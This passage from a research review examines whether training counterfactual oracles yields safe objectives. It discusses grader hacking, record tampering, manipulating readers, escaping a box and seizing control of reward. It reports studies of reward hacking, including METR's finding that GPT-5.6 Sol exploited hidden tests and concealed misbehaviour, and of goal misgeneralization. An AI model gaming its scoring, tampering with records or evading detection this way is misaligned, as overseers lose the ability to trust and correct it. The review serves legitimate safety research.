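The same participant suggested training the oracle until it is useful, then letting it keep learning from hidden answers as conditions change. Trazzi agreed that this should work and said he had been imprecise in stating earlier that online learning would fail. The participant said the combination was probably not original either, and thought the new part was that nobody sees an answer until the end of any episode the oracle learns from. Trazzi agreed, but still described the set-up as training in a sandbox and then fixing the weights. The participant replied that this missed a crucial point, and cited Christiano's procedure for handling changing conditions.

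Earlier training reduces the number of mistakes that the online stage has to correct. If it cuts the expected number of hidden bad answers from ten to one, the expected number that people read falls from 990 to 99, because the ratio of read to hidden bad answers is always (1 − ε)/ε. This is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that people never read a bad answer. Earlier training also adds uncertainty. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that several policies can minimize the loss on a historical data set and then behave differently on new questions.

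Hubinger considered a related compromise for objectives whose rewards are too rare to learn from. With two oracles, developers could raise the probability of erasing the second answer from 1 to 50 percent whenever the first is erased, giving them an example every 200 rounds instead of every 10,000. For a tree of subquestions, Hubinger suggested raising the erasure probability with each further subquestion, or making the reward grow exponentially with depth. The larger reward gives the rare case more weight in the expected total but does not produce more examples of it.

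### Choosing what the oracle values

Another reply to Trazzi was that designers choose the oracle's value function, so they can choose one that covers only the current answer. Such an oracle would not care about later versions of itself and would have no reason to escape on their behalf. Trazzi agreed, provided the oracle also reasons causally. If designers can choose the whole formula this way, the proof again applies in full, regardless of the size of ε. But that requires specifying the objective directly, which Trazzi said the argument had assumed was possible.

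Christiano also doubted that shutting the oracle down after each answer would produce the same result. Because everything is reset each time, the oracle has no experience from which to learn that a shutdown may follow. Developers who cannot choose the value function have to ask what their training procedure tends to produce, and Christiano wanted the whole discussion to proceed this way. He objected to arguments that, because manipulation does not raise the reward, a system trying to raise its reward will not manipulate. He wanted an argument that a system with the desired property exists among the possible networks and that training will find it.

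A commenter on Dai's post gave an example in which the result depends on the training procedure. If the network fails a scored episode, the developers replace its parameters with random ones, and if it succeeds, they leave them unchanged. Suppose one network passes 90 percent of its scored episodes, while another uses its published answers to steer people towards easier questions and passes 99 percent. After 50 scored episodes, the first has a 0.5 percent chance of having survived and the second about 60 percent. The procedure favours the network that manipulates its readers, even though the developers never scored a published answer and chose the scored episodes at random.

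Gradient descent works differently, because each correction depends only on the loss in the current episode and doesn't reinforce whatever made the question easy. The commenter withdrew the argument as applied to gradient descent but still thought it might hold for evolutionary algorithms, which keep and copy the systems that do best. Christiano said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing reward within each episode. Hubinger thought that even these algorithms could plausibly produce a network that optimizes for later episodes, if such networks are simpler or easier for training to find.

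## Why the same training scores fit both safe and unsafe objectives

Like the two bankruptcy forecasters described at the start, systems with different aims can earn identical scores until one of them has a chance to interfere with the outcome or the scoring computer. Hubinger's worry about networks that optimize for later episodes is one case of this problem.

### Four objectives with identical scores

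Return to the firm whose profit is equally likely to be 2 or 10. As before, F is its actual profit and f the recorded one. Let F₀ be the profit it would have earned without any influence from the oracle. Suppose training has produced a system that really does pursue an objective. That objective could be any of these:

- minimize the true distance (o − F)², where the oracle considers only which answer o to give
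- minimize the recorded distance (o − f)² by any available means
- minimize the true distance (o − F)² by any available means, including changing the firm's profit
- minimize (o − F₀)², which treats the profit as beyond the oracle's influence

As long as the box holds, the grader works, and scored answers stay hidden, F, f and F₀ are equal. All four oracles then report 6 and have an average penalty of 16.

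The table shows what each oracle does in a scored episode if it knows of one opportunity to do something else. In the first case, someone will read a forecast for company 20 that should have stayed hidden, so the company will earn 4.2 + 0.6o instead of 6. The other two cases concern the firm that earns 2 or 10.

| What the oracle minimizes | Someone will read the forecast for company 20 | It can control the firm's profit | It can alter the recorded profit |
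|---|---|---|---|
| True distance, by choice of answer only | Reports 10.5 | Reports 6 | Reports 6 |
| Recorded distance, by any means | Reports 10.5 | Fixes the profit and forecasts it | Makes the record match its forecast |
| True distance, by any means | Reports 10.5 | Fixes the profit and forecasts it | Reports 6 and leaves the record alone |
| Distance to the uninfluenced profit F₀ | Reports 6 | Reports 6 | Reports 6 |

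The formula (o − F)² appears twice because it does not specify which acts the oracle compares. Only the oracle that aims at F₀ behaves well in every case, and the loss that the developers compute does not include F₀.

More data of the same kind would not help distinguish two objectives that predict every training answer equally well. Even a million further answers would leave their relative odds unchanged. Random selection makes hidden answers resemble the ones people read, but it does not show which objective produced the answers.

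Data that did include an opportunity could make the problem worse. If someone reads the forecast of 6 for company 20, the company earns 7.8, and the oracle that aims at F₀ gets a penalty of 3.24. The other three oracles report 10.5 and get no penalty. The safest objective therefore gets the worst score unless the developers notice the leak and discard the episode.

### From a secure grader to an unnatural agent

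In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai claimed that a secure grader rules out reward hacking. Turner objected that a secure grader is a large assumption. He argued that making the grader very hard to hack would have the same problem as boxing, because the developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Dai asked whether isolating the answer until scoring wouldn't at least be much safer.

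Isolation reduces a system's opportunities to hack its grader. Turner was asking what the system would do with any that remained. Christiano thought this question belonged under inner alignment, and he found it hard to see how anyone could consider the two separately. A network might hack its grader, tamper with its training in some other way, or copy itself to other hardware. In each case, the question is whether training would produce the behaviour even though gradient descent does not push towards it.

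Dai then restated the problem to check his understanding. Developers want training to produce a system that minimizes the actual distance to the label, not the computed distance. Systems of either kind behave identically in every episode without hacking, so telling them apart would take another technique, such as examining the network's internals. Dai thought such a technique would fully answer Turner, because the system would no longer be looking for ways to do harm.

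Dai soon found a gap in this. A system that minimizes the actual distance could also do this by changing the label, which for a business oracle means changing the firm's profit. It might never break out of its box, but it would still be trying to. This led him to the "unnatural" agent mentioned earlier, which corresponds to the table's last row. Getting training to produce this agent seemed to him a harder inner alignment problem than he had thought.

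How unnatural the safe objective is depends on what else the system does. A planner that can predict its effect on the firm's profit would have to ignore that prediction whenever it chose an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's small network did not compare consequences, so it had no such prediction to ignore.

### Consequence-blind oracles

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. They consider full consequence-blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training setup that would make it more likely.

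An oracle could estimate the probability of each outcome and report it, or it could also calculate which report would earn the best score. Under a proper scoring rule, the extra calculation gains nothing in training, so the simpler policy has an advantage, which is one reason for hope. The two policies can differ when a forecast affects the event. Suppose that announcing an 80 percent chance of some event would make its probability 80 percent, and announcing 30 percent would make it 30 percent. The score-maximizer would choose 80 percent because that leaves the outcome less uncertain, with an expected squared penalty of 0.16 compared with 0.21. Honest reporting favors neither forecast, so something else must determine which one the oracle announces.

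Ignoring the consequences of its forecasts does not determine which world an oracle describes. An oracle might model a system that publishes forecasts about company 20 without identifying that system as itself. To predict the profit, it would have to predict the published forecast, which depends on how that system predicts another copy, and so on. This can lead back to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the oracle's own forecast with that of a simpler system. If the simple system always repeats last year's profit, say 5, the oracle predicts 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2 and the loop disappears. They think specifying the simple system could be quite easy, but letting the oracle influence the choice would be risky.

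An oracle can also end up predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer for either of two reasons. It may know that people will read the answer but aim to describe a world where they don't. Or it may aim to describe the real world but falsely believe that nobody will read the answer. Hudson and Treutlein compare the first case to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose an answer that impresses friends in the real one.

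They would prefer the false belief, because a system that does not know it can affect the world has no reason to try, but they think it would be much harder to install. Developers would have to find and remove the network's representation of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never infer its own existence. Even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a clue. A business oracle would encounter such clues constantly, because forecasts help move markets.

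An oracle's objective may be to give the most accurate forecast it can when it answers, or to have its forecast match the eventual outcome. If an oracle with the second objective forecasts a profit of 6 and someone later asks it for advice about the same firm, it has a reason to give advice that keeps the profit at 6. Training scores can't distinguish the two objectives if the oracle never gets a chance during training to influence an outcome it has already forecast.

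The last distinction is between causal reasoning and acausal reasoning, which allows deals between oracles. According to Hudson and Treutlein, acausal reasoning can undo the benefit of myopia. An oracle that cares only about the current question may still give a slightly worse answer if doing so indicates that its copies are giving answers that help with the current question. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training produces causal reasoning by default, but a clever acausal oracle would behave like a causal one whenever acausal reasoning brought no advantage.

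Some of these distinctions do leave traces in the scores if developers train on randomly hidden answers instead of historical records.

| Distinction | Can historical records settle it? | Can randomly hidden answers settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the world with its forecast published, or without | No | Yes, if publication changes the outcome noticeably |
| Aims at an unread world, or believes it is in one | No | No, because the answers are the same |
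| Tries to be accurate when it answers, or in hindsight | No | Only if it can act again before the outcome |
| Counts later questions, or only the current one | No | Only if counting later ones makes scored answers worse |
| Reasons causally or acausally | No | Only if acausal reasoning makes scored answers worse |

The first row shows the main thing erasure adds to training. An oracle that predicts what happens when its answer is published forecasts 10.5 for company 20, and it incurs a penalty of 20.25 whenever the device hides that answer. Historical records don't provide this correction.

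### Myopia as a learned property

Hudson and Treutlein describe two objectives that fit the same training data but count every question the oracle will ever answer. An oracle that maximizes total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes total inaccuracy does best by avoiding questions altogether.

A safe and an unsafe objective can differ by only a constant. Suppose one oracle scores 100 minus the squared error on each answer, and another scores the negative of the squared error. If a firm is equally likely to earn 2 or 10, both oracles report 6. But with each further question like this, the first oracle gains 84 points on average and the second loses 16. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so training cannot determine whether the oracle favours more questions or fewer.

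In the discussion of Dai's post, Hubinger distinguishes two ways a non-myopic system could arise. In population-based training, developers train many networks side by side and keep those that do best over time. This explicitly rewards performance across episodes, so the written objective is at fault, which makes it a failure of outer alignment. Hubinger also thinks it plausible that ordinary training could produce a non-myopic system, which would be a failure of inner alignment.

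Dai doubted this for gradient descent. He argued that a farsighted network probably has parameters that control how far ahead it plans, and that shortening its horizon a little would improve its score in the current episode. Training would therefore keep shortening the horizon until the network was fully myopic. Hubinger replied that the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which makes later rewards count for less, applies only to steps within an episode. An agent that has learned to plan over those steps might naturally keep planning past the end of the episode, especially in the real world, where one episode can affect the next. Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained on labelled outcomes need not have several steps in an episode, so it has no discount factor to extend.

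Dai's answer is persuasive for an oracle that outputs a single number. It is less persuasive for an oracle built from a language model already trained to complete long tasks, because that model may have learned multi-step planning before it receives its first forecasting question.

### Does accurate prediction lead to planning?

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022), a set of working notes on LessWrong, argues that training for accuracy alone may produce a dangerous consequentialist, a system that pursues its objective like an expected utility maximizer and considers every route to it, including manipulation and hacking. If such a system had to predict a camera's input, it could seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever.

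The post argues that a predictor could learn to manipulate people even if it never had a chance to do so in training. General abilities work better than narrow tricks on hard prediction problems, so training selects for generality. Once people use a sufficiently general predictor, it will understand that its answers affect the world. Well before it understands this, it will be making thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to examine, which computations to run first and when to stop thinking. Training has made those decisions serve accuracy. When new options appear, such as taking over more computing power, the predictor would naturally generalize by using them for accuracy too.

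The post presents this conclusion as a default assumption, not a logical necessity, and expresses doubt about it. The author says in the comments that no theorem supports it.

A commenter objects that the argument starts with a finished consequentialist in a box, whereas developers obtain a predictor by fitting a model to past data. Let L_m(μ) be the average loss of predictor μ on data gathered while predictor m was in use. A system that steers the world towards easy predictions does well on L_μ(μ), which takes its own influence into account. Gradient descent ignores that influence, so the commenter thinks training selects for something closer to

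L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m).

This is the gap between μ's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on the same data. Making the world more predictable lowers both losses, so the gap doesn't necessarily shrink.

The bank-run example shows the difference. L_μ(μ) is lowest for the announcement that a run is certain. Under the squared penalty, L* is the square of the difference between the announced and actual chance of a run, which is about 0.003 for the announcement of certainty and zero for the three self-confirming announcements of 10, 60 and 90 percent. L* therefore fits the result of repeated retraining, which ends at 10 or 90 percent and not at certainty. Retraining does not end at 60 percent because that announcement is unstable.

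The post's author objected that a system could also reduce L* to zero by filling its input with unpredictable noise. The commenter replied that this solution would be unstable too, because as long as any pattern remained in the input, gradient descent would train the system to predict it, regardless of the long-term benefit of adding more noise.

The commenter's main argument is that if part of the network makes current predictions worse in order to make later ones easier, gradient descent weakens that part. Nothing in training counteracts this.

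A small model can test this. Let a network forecast company 20's profit as 6 + h·d, where d is the distortion that would help it later and h is how strongly it acts on such opportunities. If its answer is hidden, the loss is h²d², and each step of gradient descent on h gives

h ← h · (1 − 2ηd²).

With d = 1 and η = 0.05, each correction removes a tenth of the remaining h, so 44 corrections reduce it to about one percent of its original value. With d = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 4,600 corrections. With d = 0, h does not change. These numbers are invented, but they show that gradient descent quickly removes an influence that greatly reduces accuracy, slowly removes one that slightly reduces it, and does not remove one that leaves accuracy unchanged, such as alarming words around a correct number.

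Training can correct the network only if the opportunity also arises in a scored episode. Rare opportunities, such as questions about bank runs, may all arise in episodes where people read the answer, which are not scored.

The post's author raised a related objection, that a consequentialist would behave like a harmless predictor while it was too weak to do better, then deceive its developers once it was strong enough. The commenter doubted that training could produce such a planner. Before training produced one that always knew whether it was in training, it would produce planners that sometimes guessed wrong, and gradient descent would weaken them. Learning not to plan for influence also seems easier than learning to plan for it while hiding it. This is plausible if wrong guesses are common and training penalizes them heavily, but neither side gave experimental evidence that networks develop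 this way.

The commenter also pointed out that a system that predicts well in training and then crashes in use, or displays a picture of a paperclip, would fit the same data. Fitting the data is therefore no evidence for a hidden consequentialist over these alternatives. But the hypotheses are not equally likely before considering the data, because an ability to plan, unlike a tendency to crash, may help a network make difficult predictions.

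The argument about sacrificed accuracy applies to systems that value later episodes, but not to a myopic system that breaks into a firm and rigs its profit to match the current forecast, since this makes the forecast more accurate. A failed attempt might waste computation and worsen the answer, in which case gradient descent would discourage it. A successful attempt would leave no error for gradient descent to correct, as Christiano conceded about tampering with the grader.

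The post's argument is weakest where it moves from the network's internal decisions to its actions in the world. Training has tested how the network chooses what to examine next an enormous number of times, but never whether it would seize a computer to forecast better.

### The goal and the signal that reports it

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that an agent cannot use reward data to distinguish a goal from the signal that reports it. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which the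 reward equals the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. For the oracle, the firm's actual profit F corresponds to the box, and the recorded profit f to the camera's number.

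Both models still fit the training scores if the designers flag such rewards as false. If they press a button whenever the paper is in place, the agent can hypothesize that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This exception complicates the proximal model, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether repeated complications like this could make an agent disregard that model.

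The conclusion that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward depends on six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
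6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder, a technology news site, that if all of these hold, deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In the interview, Cohen says the argument moves the uncertainty about the future into its premises, and that he has designed an agent for which the second premise fails.

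Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. Cohen says it would fail for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. An agent that already has to model computers and cameras in detail can represent the proximal model with little added complexity. An oracle for business questions is closer to that kind of agent, because it has to understand how companies record their profits.

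Myopia weakens the fourth premise because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Suppose an oracle assigns a 1 percent probability to its score depending on the record, and testing this would lower its score by 100 points. If the score does depend on the record, falsifying the record saves 16 points on every later question about a firm that earns 2 or 10. The test is worthwhile only if the oracle cares about its score on more than 625 such questions, so a myopic oracle would not run it.

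But a myopic oracle could tamper without testing. If it reports 6 and also changes the record to 6, its expected penalty falls from 16 to 0.99 × 16 = 15.84. Changing the record lowers the penalty if the score depends on the record and has no effect otherwise, so even a small chance that it does is enough reason to tamper when tampering has no other downside. Cohen notes that time limits have a similar weakness. An agent that maximizes reward until a clock stops it may be able to break the clock, so designers have to consider how long it would take to do that as well as to seize power.

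The best-known criticism is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. The interviewer cites Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* and a follow-up post, and illustrates the idea with dog breeding. Suppose a breeder repeatedly breeds from the dog that does best at a task, without ever giving a treat. The later dogs become good at the task, but none of them has learned to want a reward. Similarly, training may use reward to select among possible networks without making the resulting network seek it.

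Cohen gives two answers. First, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the on-screen score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can interfere with that observation whatever people call it. Second, he thinks a system that maximizes reward far better than any person is probably trying to. To him, saying that a chess program just wants to win is another way of saying that it has an enormous bias towards the distal model.

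The interviewer also raises evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making them pursue it directly. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only through real lives, and that it has not yet had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use a model of the world to test a policy in situations that have not yet occurred, so he expects it to discard policies that neglect reward much sooner than evolution would.

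Cohen's first answer applies to agents that must discover their goal while they work. The counterfactual oracle in the training loop described earlier receives a question and returns a number. The training procedure uses the resulting score to adjust the oracle's parameters, but the oracle never observes the score and so can't treat it as evidence of its goal. That would change if developers gave the oracle a record of its past answers and scores to learn from, which is how Trazzi expected a real oracle to work.

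## Experiments on whether trained systems pursue the objective they were given

Even if an oracle never observes its score, training may have taught it to do whatever raised that score. To find out what a trained system has learned, researchers have to test it in situations where doing the task and scoring well require different behavior. Most such experiments use agents that act over many steps, and the results depend heavily on the training data and the learning method.

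### High scores without the intended work

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The written objective was to solve each task within its rules, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke them. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

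METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depends on how it counts the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
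| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first and last differ by a factor of more than 20 for the same model on the same tasks.

In the oracle case, a properly completed task corresponds to the actual profit F and a high score to the recorded profit f. GPT-5.6 Sol could do the work or cheat by getting at the tests, and it sometimes cheated despite its instructions. This is a reason not to rely on a prompt to give an oracle its objective, but it does not establish that the model aimed to maximize its score. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, which suggests that the cheating does not come from a single fixed aim.

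METR was partly reassured that the model's misconduct, which included concealing misbehaviour, was overt enough for people to detect. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to evade detection rather than to behave well.

METR and Redwood Research jointly investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found that OpenAI's agents put sustained effort into tricking an evaluation's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

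*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines how cheating during training affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. It trains language models on tasks where they can learn to hack the reward, then tests them for other kinds of misaligned behaviour. Misalignment rose clearly at about the point where a model began to hack, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This comparison alone cannot prove that hacking caused the change, since the models that learned to hack may have differed in other ways.

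In a second comparison, some models trained with "inoculation prompts", which presented hacking as aligned behaviour. These models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked, so the prompts changed what the models learned even though the reward still favoured hacking. An oracle's learned objective may therefore depend on the text that accompanies each question during training as well as on the scoring formula.

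*Shallow Beliefs* also trained the model on synthetic documents meant to make it believe the same message, that hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour. The model then expressed this belief far more often than before, even in debate and under adversarial prompting, and described its own hacking more favourably. But the documents did not protect it from the wider misalignment.

This bears on Hudson and Treutlein's suggestion that an oracle would be safer if it falsely believed that nobody reads its answers. Developers would probably check for such a belief by questioning the oracle, but the synthetic documents produced a belief that held up under several kinds of questioning and still did not have the intended effect. That belief was about hacking rather than who reads the answers, so the result is a reason for caution about the suggestion but does not refute it.

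### The coin at the end of the level

Work on simpler agents had already shown that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The written objective gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

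Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards in training, and the agent had learned something closer to moving right.

They call this goal misgeneralization and define it so as to exclude mere incompetence. Let τ be the agent's behaviour in the new setting, R a possible goal and η(R) the prior probability of that goal. The probability of the behaviour, if the agent is pursuing some goal, is

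p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η(R), summed over the possible goals R.

A similar sum, p_dev(τ), covers "devices", meaning policies not optimized for any goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low but p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They also say their experiments do not show that the network learned a search process, since an agent can misgeneralize without one.

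Another of their tests complicates the idea of a single learned objective. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it reached it, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Researchers who want to find an oracle's objective inside a network and replace it could make the same mistake.

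### When training produced the intended goal

The same game provides good evidence that training can work. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and placing it at random in more of the training levels helped further. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of levels missed them less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

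*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, replicated the original failure and tried a different remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it appeared in testing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalization without varied rewards. Its agent trained with the coin always at the right, then kept learning in the test levels without reward information.

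Some proxies were harder to remove. In a maze where an agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area near the upper right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The agent could have earned the training reward by following either colour or shape, so the result depended on which feature the network learned more readily.

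The remedies that worked added situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. For the counterfactual oracle, random erasure already distinguishes forecasting what happens when the answer is published from forecasting what happens when nobody reads it. Developers would need other data to distinguish actual profit from recorded profit. They would have to stage episodes in which the oracle could alter the record, notice whenever it did, and score it on the actual profit.

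Moving the coin in CoinRun is easy, and the game program always has the coin's true position. An oracle's developers would find it much harder to invent every kind of tampering that a capable system might discover. If the oracle could distinguish staged opportunities to tamper from real ones, it might also learn to behave well only in the staged ones. The CoinRun experiments provide no evidence about this, because nothing in the game gave the agents a reason to distinguish tests from ordinary levels.

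### Learners that change their own future data

By making a prediction, a forecaster can change the data that developers later use to judge it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to see which learning methods exploit this.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The written objective is to minimize the squared error, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but if the first number normally has a variance of 1, it reduces the expected error in the next round by about 1.

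Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never made this sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the surviving learners often made the sacrifice. This supports Hubinger's distinction between the two kinds of training, at least for very simple learners.

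Erasure would do little to prevent this. Suppose a device hides 1 percent of the answers and scores only those, and a prediction above 0.5 makes the next round easier only if people read it. The distortion adds 0.25 to the error in every scored round. People have read the previous answer in 99 percent of scored rounds, so the average reduction in error is 0.99 instead of 1. Selection between learners would therefore favour the distortion almost as strongly as without erasure. Krueger and colleagues did not run this version, but the arithmetic follows from their set-up.

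Their second test concerns myopia. An agent plays a game against its own previous move and can "defect" or "cooperate". The rewards are as follows:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round. Cooperating makes the next round worth a full point more, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should consider only the current round and defect.

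Simple policy-gradient learners learned to defect. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate, failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. After it has defected for a while, each further defection earns −0.5, which lowers its estimate for defecting, whereas after it has cooperated for a while, each further cooperation earns 0. The two estimates can therefore stay close together, even though defecting would earn more in any given round.

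No part of this agent plans ahead. It attributes the effect of its previous move to its current one, because the two are usually the same. An oracle could make the same mistake if it learned from average scores and its past answers affected the difficulty of later questions. Setting the discount factor to zero in the training code is therefore not enough to make the learned behaviour myopic.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next round easier helps the learner that arrives next instead of itself. Swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour to close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and very short selection intervals the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

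The remedy did not work well in a third, larger simulation, where a system predicted which news articles users would click. Users became more interested in the topics the system showed them, and some left the service. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above about 60 percent. So a weak forecaster may pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail.

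### Forecasts that sway a decision

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a setting closer to that of an oracle whose readers act on its answers. A decision maker asks a predictor what would happen under each available action, then tends to choose the action with the most attractive forecast. The predictor's score depends only on its forecast for the chosen action.

An example that Hudson takes from earlier work shows the incentive. The decision maker wants a certain outcome, which has a 50 percent chance under action A and a 25 percent chance under action B. Honest forecasts lead to A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the predictor claims that A offers only a 20 percent chance, the decision maker chooses B. The predictor's forecast for B is honest, so its expected score is

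0.25 · log 0.25 + 0.75 · log 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

It scores better because B's outcome is easier to predict, and nobody ever checks its false forecast for A.

Hudson trained neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The written objective was forecast accuracy for the chosen action, and the gradient deliberately included the effect of the forecasts on that choice. The networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the benefit to the decision maker levelled off. Training the networks on historical data first did not change the results much.

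The networks did what the written objective rewarded, so the failure was in the objective, not in inner alignment. Hudson changed the objective by having two predictors compete. Each one's score was reduced by the other's, so neither gained from steering the decision maker towards a predictable action. Accuracy then improved for all the actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

A second experiment started with networks that had already become manipulative. Hudson removed the part of the gradient that ran through the decision maker's choice, which is roughly what happens when a forecaster trains on outcomes it cannot affect. The manipulation decreased, which agrees with the argument that gradient descent weakens an influence that reduces accuracy and brings no benefit in the current episode. Competition between two differing predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation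 faster and further.

Since Hudson built the influence into the gradient, the simulation does not show that ordinary training would produce manipulative forecasters. Hudson lists other ways they might arise. For example, a network might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might train only on historical data and then generalize badly once its forecasts can change events. The simulation does not directly test either possibility.

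Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a large language model makes forecasts that change the outcomes on which it is then scored. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) studies a related question. It had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro forecast markets during two historical episodes, one of them the dot-com bubble of 1996 to 2001. Each successive condition gave the models more information about reflexivity, George Soros's theory that prices and forecasts shape the economy they describe. The experiment tests whether a model can use the idea of feedback, but it cannot show whether a model would exploit feedback, because the forecasts cannot change past prices.

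No published test of a counterfactual oracle appears to be more demanding than the 26-company simulation in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A stronger test would need a forecaster that can model its readers, a simulated market that reacts to published answers, and some way to influence the score that was not available in training. Researchers could then compare networks trained on hidden answers with networks trained on published ones.

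### From reward-trained agents to predictors

Results from reinforcement learning only partly apply to such a forecaster, because the two kinds of training respond differently to a successful hack. Suppose a network honestly forecasts 6 for the firm that is equally likely to earn 2 or 10, but in 1 percent of scored episodes it also alters the record to match its forecast. Honest episodes have an average reward of −16 and hacked ones a reward of 0, so the overall average is −15.84. Reinforcement learning with that average as its baseline gives the hack an advantage of 15.84, which makes the network more likely to repeat it.

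Christiano observed that supervised learning neither strengthens such a hack nor removes it. The agents in *Shallow Beliefs* could therefore learn to hack from their training in a way that a supervised forecaster would not. A forecaster might still start hacking for some other reason and then keep doing it.

Goal misgeneralization applies more readily to forecasters, because supervised networks also rely on features that happen to predict the right answer in training, a comparison Langosco and colleagues make. For a forecaster, however, the usual result would be a bad forecast, such as one based on an auditor's name. A forecaster that only fits numbers cannot pursue a wrong goal the way a CoinRun agent can when it uses all its skill to reach the wrong place.

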